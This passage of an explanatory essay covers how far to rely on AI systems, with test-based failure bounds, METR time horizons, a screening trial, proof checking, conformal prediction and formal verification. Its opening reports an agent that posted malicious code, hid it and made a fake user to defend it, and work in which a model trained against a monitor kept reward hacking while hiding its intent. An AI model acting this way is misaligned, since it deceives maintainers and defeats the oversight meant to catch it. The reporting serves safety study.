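Christiano gave an example from a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. By his account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but the agent clearly kept its skill while doing something its developers did not want.

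Penalties can make such behaviour harder to see. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to detect reward hacking in a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The figure is his judgement, and none of the experiments above measures that risk. In an interview that month, summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

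## Decide how far to rely on the system

Christiano's odds are a personal judgement about systems that don't exist yet. For an existing system with a defined job, testers can often calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. The limit depends on how many cases they tried and how closely those cases match those it will handle in use.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is

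(1 − p)^n.

Statisticians usually reject any failure rate p that would produce no failures in n independent trials less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that, and a system that fails once in a thousand cases would still pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes three million tests without a failure.

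The tests must also be independent. Three thousand video frames from 30 car journeys are closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and 30 tests without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 10 per cent. The rule also doesn't apply when developers fix the failures and rerun the same cases, because they have then fitted the system to those cases.

### When use differs from testing

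If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in testing.

If a system passes 3,000 randomly drawn tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. That bound rises to 2 per cent if some kinds of input may be up to 20 times as common in use as in the tests. For example, suppose a medical classifier fails on every picture from one type of scanner and on no others, and that scanner produces 0.1 per cent of the pictures that testers draw from. Testers would expect three such pictures among 3,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they draw none and the classifier gets a perfect score. In a hospital where that scanner takes 2 per cent of the pictures, the classifier would fail on 2 per cent of cases.

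Testing can't bound the failure rate on inputs it could never have included, because the system might fail on all of them. If such inputs make up 5 per cent of use, the overall bound in this example is 2 + 5 = 7 per cent.

Testers who know which kinds of input matter can make better use of 3,000 tests by running 150 on each of 20 kinds. If the system passes them all, its failure rate is below 2 per cent for every kind, and therefore for any mix of them. Knowing how a network computes its answers can help testers choose the kinds. But they can still miss one, and an agent with the wrong goal may pass every test and then fail when it gets an option that nobody tested.

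### Succeeding half the time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated these measurements with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that they found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week.

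That is a remarkable ability, but an employee who failed at half of their assignments would not be dependable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. METR fits a logistic curve, which makes the odds of success fall steadily with each doubling of task length, and these two figures are enough to extend it:

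| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | About 4 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last two rows are only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. The standard curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily over that range, so it could be very inaccurate at high success rates.

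Estimates of the 50 per cent time horizon are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes little under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

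A success rate of one half can also arise in different ways. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. A user who could recognise the tasks the agent always completes could hand those over with more confidence. But METR normally runs each task six times, and six successes out of six only rule out failure rates above 39 per cent.

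METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do tasks that the company's own researchers give them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

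Naam (2026) used data on tasks at OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate AI at real work. According to Faisal, Naam's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success, were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The forecasts were 33 and 41 times as long. However, they were extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a horizon measured on tidy tasks may not apply to a user's own work.

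### A trial in the conditions of use

The most direct way to decide how far to rely on a system is to try it on the job itself. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with six models, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

A much larger trial supports the use of AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find cancers.

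| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI support would raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

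By these rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. The AI group had some 75 more cancers detected but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have appeared only after the follow-up ended, or never. AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, which describes the trial as the only randomised one of its kind to have published results.

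The trial supports using this combination of software and radiologists in similar Swedish clinics, although it doesn't show how the model recognises a tumour. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of women and equipment, so differences in either are unlikely to explain the result. The trial gives much less assurance about a clinic with different scanners, or about the same software working without radiologists. A clinic that updates the software or changes its equipment needs new evidence.

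The trial also compared the system with the screening it would replace. Screening with AI missed about a fifth of cancers, and screening without it missed about a quarter, so rejecting the system because of the cancers it missed would not have been the safer choice.

### Checking each answer

A user who can check every answer needs much less evidence about the system that produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-written proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof showed that the theory without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so physicists could accept the steps without trusting the model.

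The committee still had to make sure that the proof proved the right thing, so before releasing it they compared its definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

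Even a proof checker can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. The post recommends further tests for Lean code written by AI, and says nobody had yet run those tests systematically on many of OpenAI's October results.

Most work has no checker as strict as Lean, so the reliability of the system still matters. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability s, and the checker accepts all right answers and a share m of wrong ones. Then

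share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − s) × m / (s + (1 − s) × m).

If the checker lets through 2 per cent of wrong answers, about 2 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong when the system is right half the time, and about 15 per cent when it is right one time in ten. This calculation assumes that the checker's 2 per cent rate stays fixed, but the rate will rise if the model learns what the checker overlooks. Vaid's faulty tests were in effect a checker that accepted wrong answers from the agents that cheated on them.

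Some answers are easy to check in only one direction. If a woman's screening suggests cancer, doctors can take a biopsy, but if it finds nothing, she goes home, and a mistake may go unnoticed for two years.

### Knowing when to abstain

A system can also be more dependable if it passes difficult cases to a person. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, does this with a statistical guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers, rather than always giving just one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

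Take a classifier that gives each photograph of a mole a probability of being harmless and a probability of being cancerous. The developers set aside 999 labelled photographs that they did not use in training, and for each one they calculate

score = 1 − the probability the classifier gave to the right answer.

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the limit. If the limit is 0.7, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.3 for a new photograph. When the classifier gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, only that answer is listed, and the system gives it. When the classifier gives "harmless" 0.6 and "cancerous" 0.4, both are listed, and the photograph goes to a doctor.

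The guarantee comes from ranking the new photograph's score among those of the 999 earlier ones. If all 1,000 photographs come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be less useful because more of them will contain both answers.

But the guarantee is an average over all photographs, including those the system passes to a doctor. Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, the system gives a single answer for 800 and passes the other 200 to a doctor with both possible answers listed. Those 200 lists must contain the right answer, so all 100 errors the guarantee permits could be among the 800, an error rate of 12.5 per cent. The errors could also fall mostly in one group of patients.

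The argument fails under distribution shift because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If some photographs become up to k times as common, the 10 per cent error rate can grow to k × 10 per cent, which at k = 10 means every answer could be wrong. The system may not abstain more often when this happens. The network that sorted digits by colour could give a wrong digit a high probability when the colours were reversed, and conformal prediction would then return a list containing only that digit.

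Developers can restore the guarantee if they know how the mix of inputs has changed. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to do this by giving more weight to the kinds of set-aside case that have become more common. This works only if the right answer for a given input hasn't changed. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès later proposed adjusting the limit after each result, which controls the long-run error rate even as conditions shift. Their method suits forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand better than cancer screening, where results may take years to arrive.

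A system can also compare each new input with its training data and abstain if the input looks unfamiliar. But this check can detect only differences in the features it measures. It may accept a photograph that looks familiar but comes from a clinic where the same appearance means cancer more often than in the training data.

### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. The basic method is to calculate the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and has two hidden units:

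h₁ = max(0, x − y) and h₂ = max(0, y − x).

The network's output is h₁ + h₂, and an engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit can reach 1, so adding the two ranges gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. But the units can't both be positive. If x is at least y, h₂ is 0, and if y is larger, h₁ is 0, so the output is at most 1 in either case. Splitting the problem into these two cases therefore proves the claim.

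Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2^300. Verification programs avoid checking most of these cases by using tighter ranges and discarding impossible combinations, but the general problem remains very hard. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden units. They proved, for example, that certain networks gave the right kind of advice throughout a defined range of positions and speeds. They also found inputs for which networks violated other properties.

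Later tools can verify much larger networks, but usually only against small changes to individual pictures. By 2022, researchers had designed networks that provably kept the correct label on about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures if every colour value changed by up to 3 per cent of its range. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier, a different network, kept the correct label on about 74 per cent under standard attacks of that size. The gap is partly because training a network to be easy to verify reduces its performance, and partly because proving that no attack exists is much harder than trying standard attacks and finding none that works.

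A proof covers only the property and inputs that the engineer specified. An image classifier proven robust to small changes in colour may still fail in fog. For a general-purpose language model, engineers cannot fully specify the property they want to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or honest answer.

Verifying a simple program that checks the model's output is often more practical than verifying the model itself. If a model recommends doses for an infusion pump, for example, a short program can reject any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers don't need to understand the model to prove that the program always enforces this maximum, but a dose below it could still be wrong for a particular patient.

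### Matching the evidence to the job

The failure rate a user can accept depends on what a failure costs. Suppose automating a decision saves £2 per case and each failure costs £500. Automation saves money overall if the failure rate is below 2/500, or 0.4 per cent. The upper bound of 0.1 per cent from 3,000 tests without a failure is low enough, but a shift could raise the failure rate twentyfold, which would put the bound at 2 per cent, above the limit. The user needs more tests, or a way to catch failures before they cost £500.

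This calculation works when losses are independent and the user can recover from them. It is a poor guide when a single failure could be ruinous, as a day without food is fatal to a small bird in winter. The number of uses also matters, because a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

| Use | Stakes and reversibility | Expected shift | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
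| Drafting letters that a person edits | Low, easy to correct | Any | Ordinary test results and a careful reader |
| Choosing containers in a warehouse | Moderate, losses add up slowly | Gradual changes in deliveries | A trial on the warehouse's own deliveries, continued monitoring and a simple rule to fall back on |
| Changing software that customers use | High, but reversible if engineers can restore the old version | Frequent | Tests that the agent cannot alter, and a gradual release |
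| Screening for cancer | High, and a missed cancer may be irreversible | New scanners, software and patients | A randomised trial in similar clinics, then monitoring and fresh tests after each change |
| Acting without supervision where one error could be catastrophic | Extreme, irreversible | Unknown, or chosen by an attacker | A reliable check on every action, or a proof that the system cannot take the dangerous ones |
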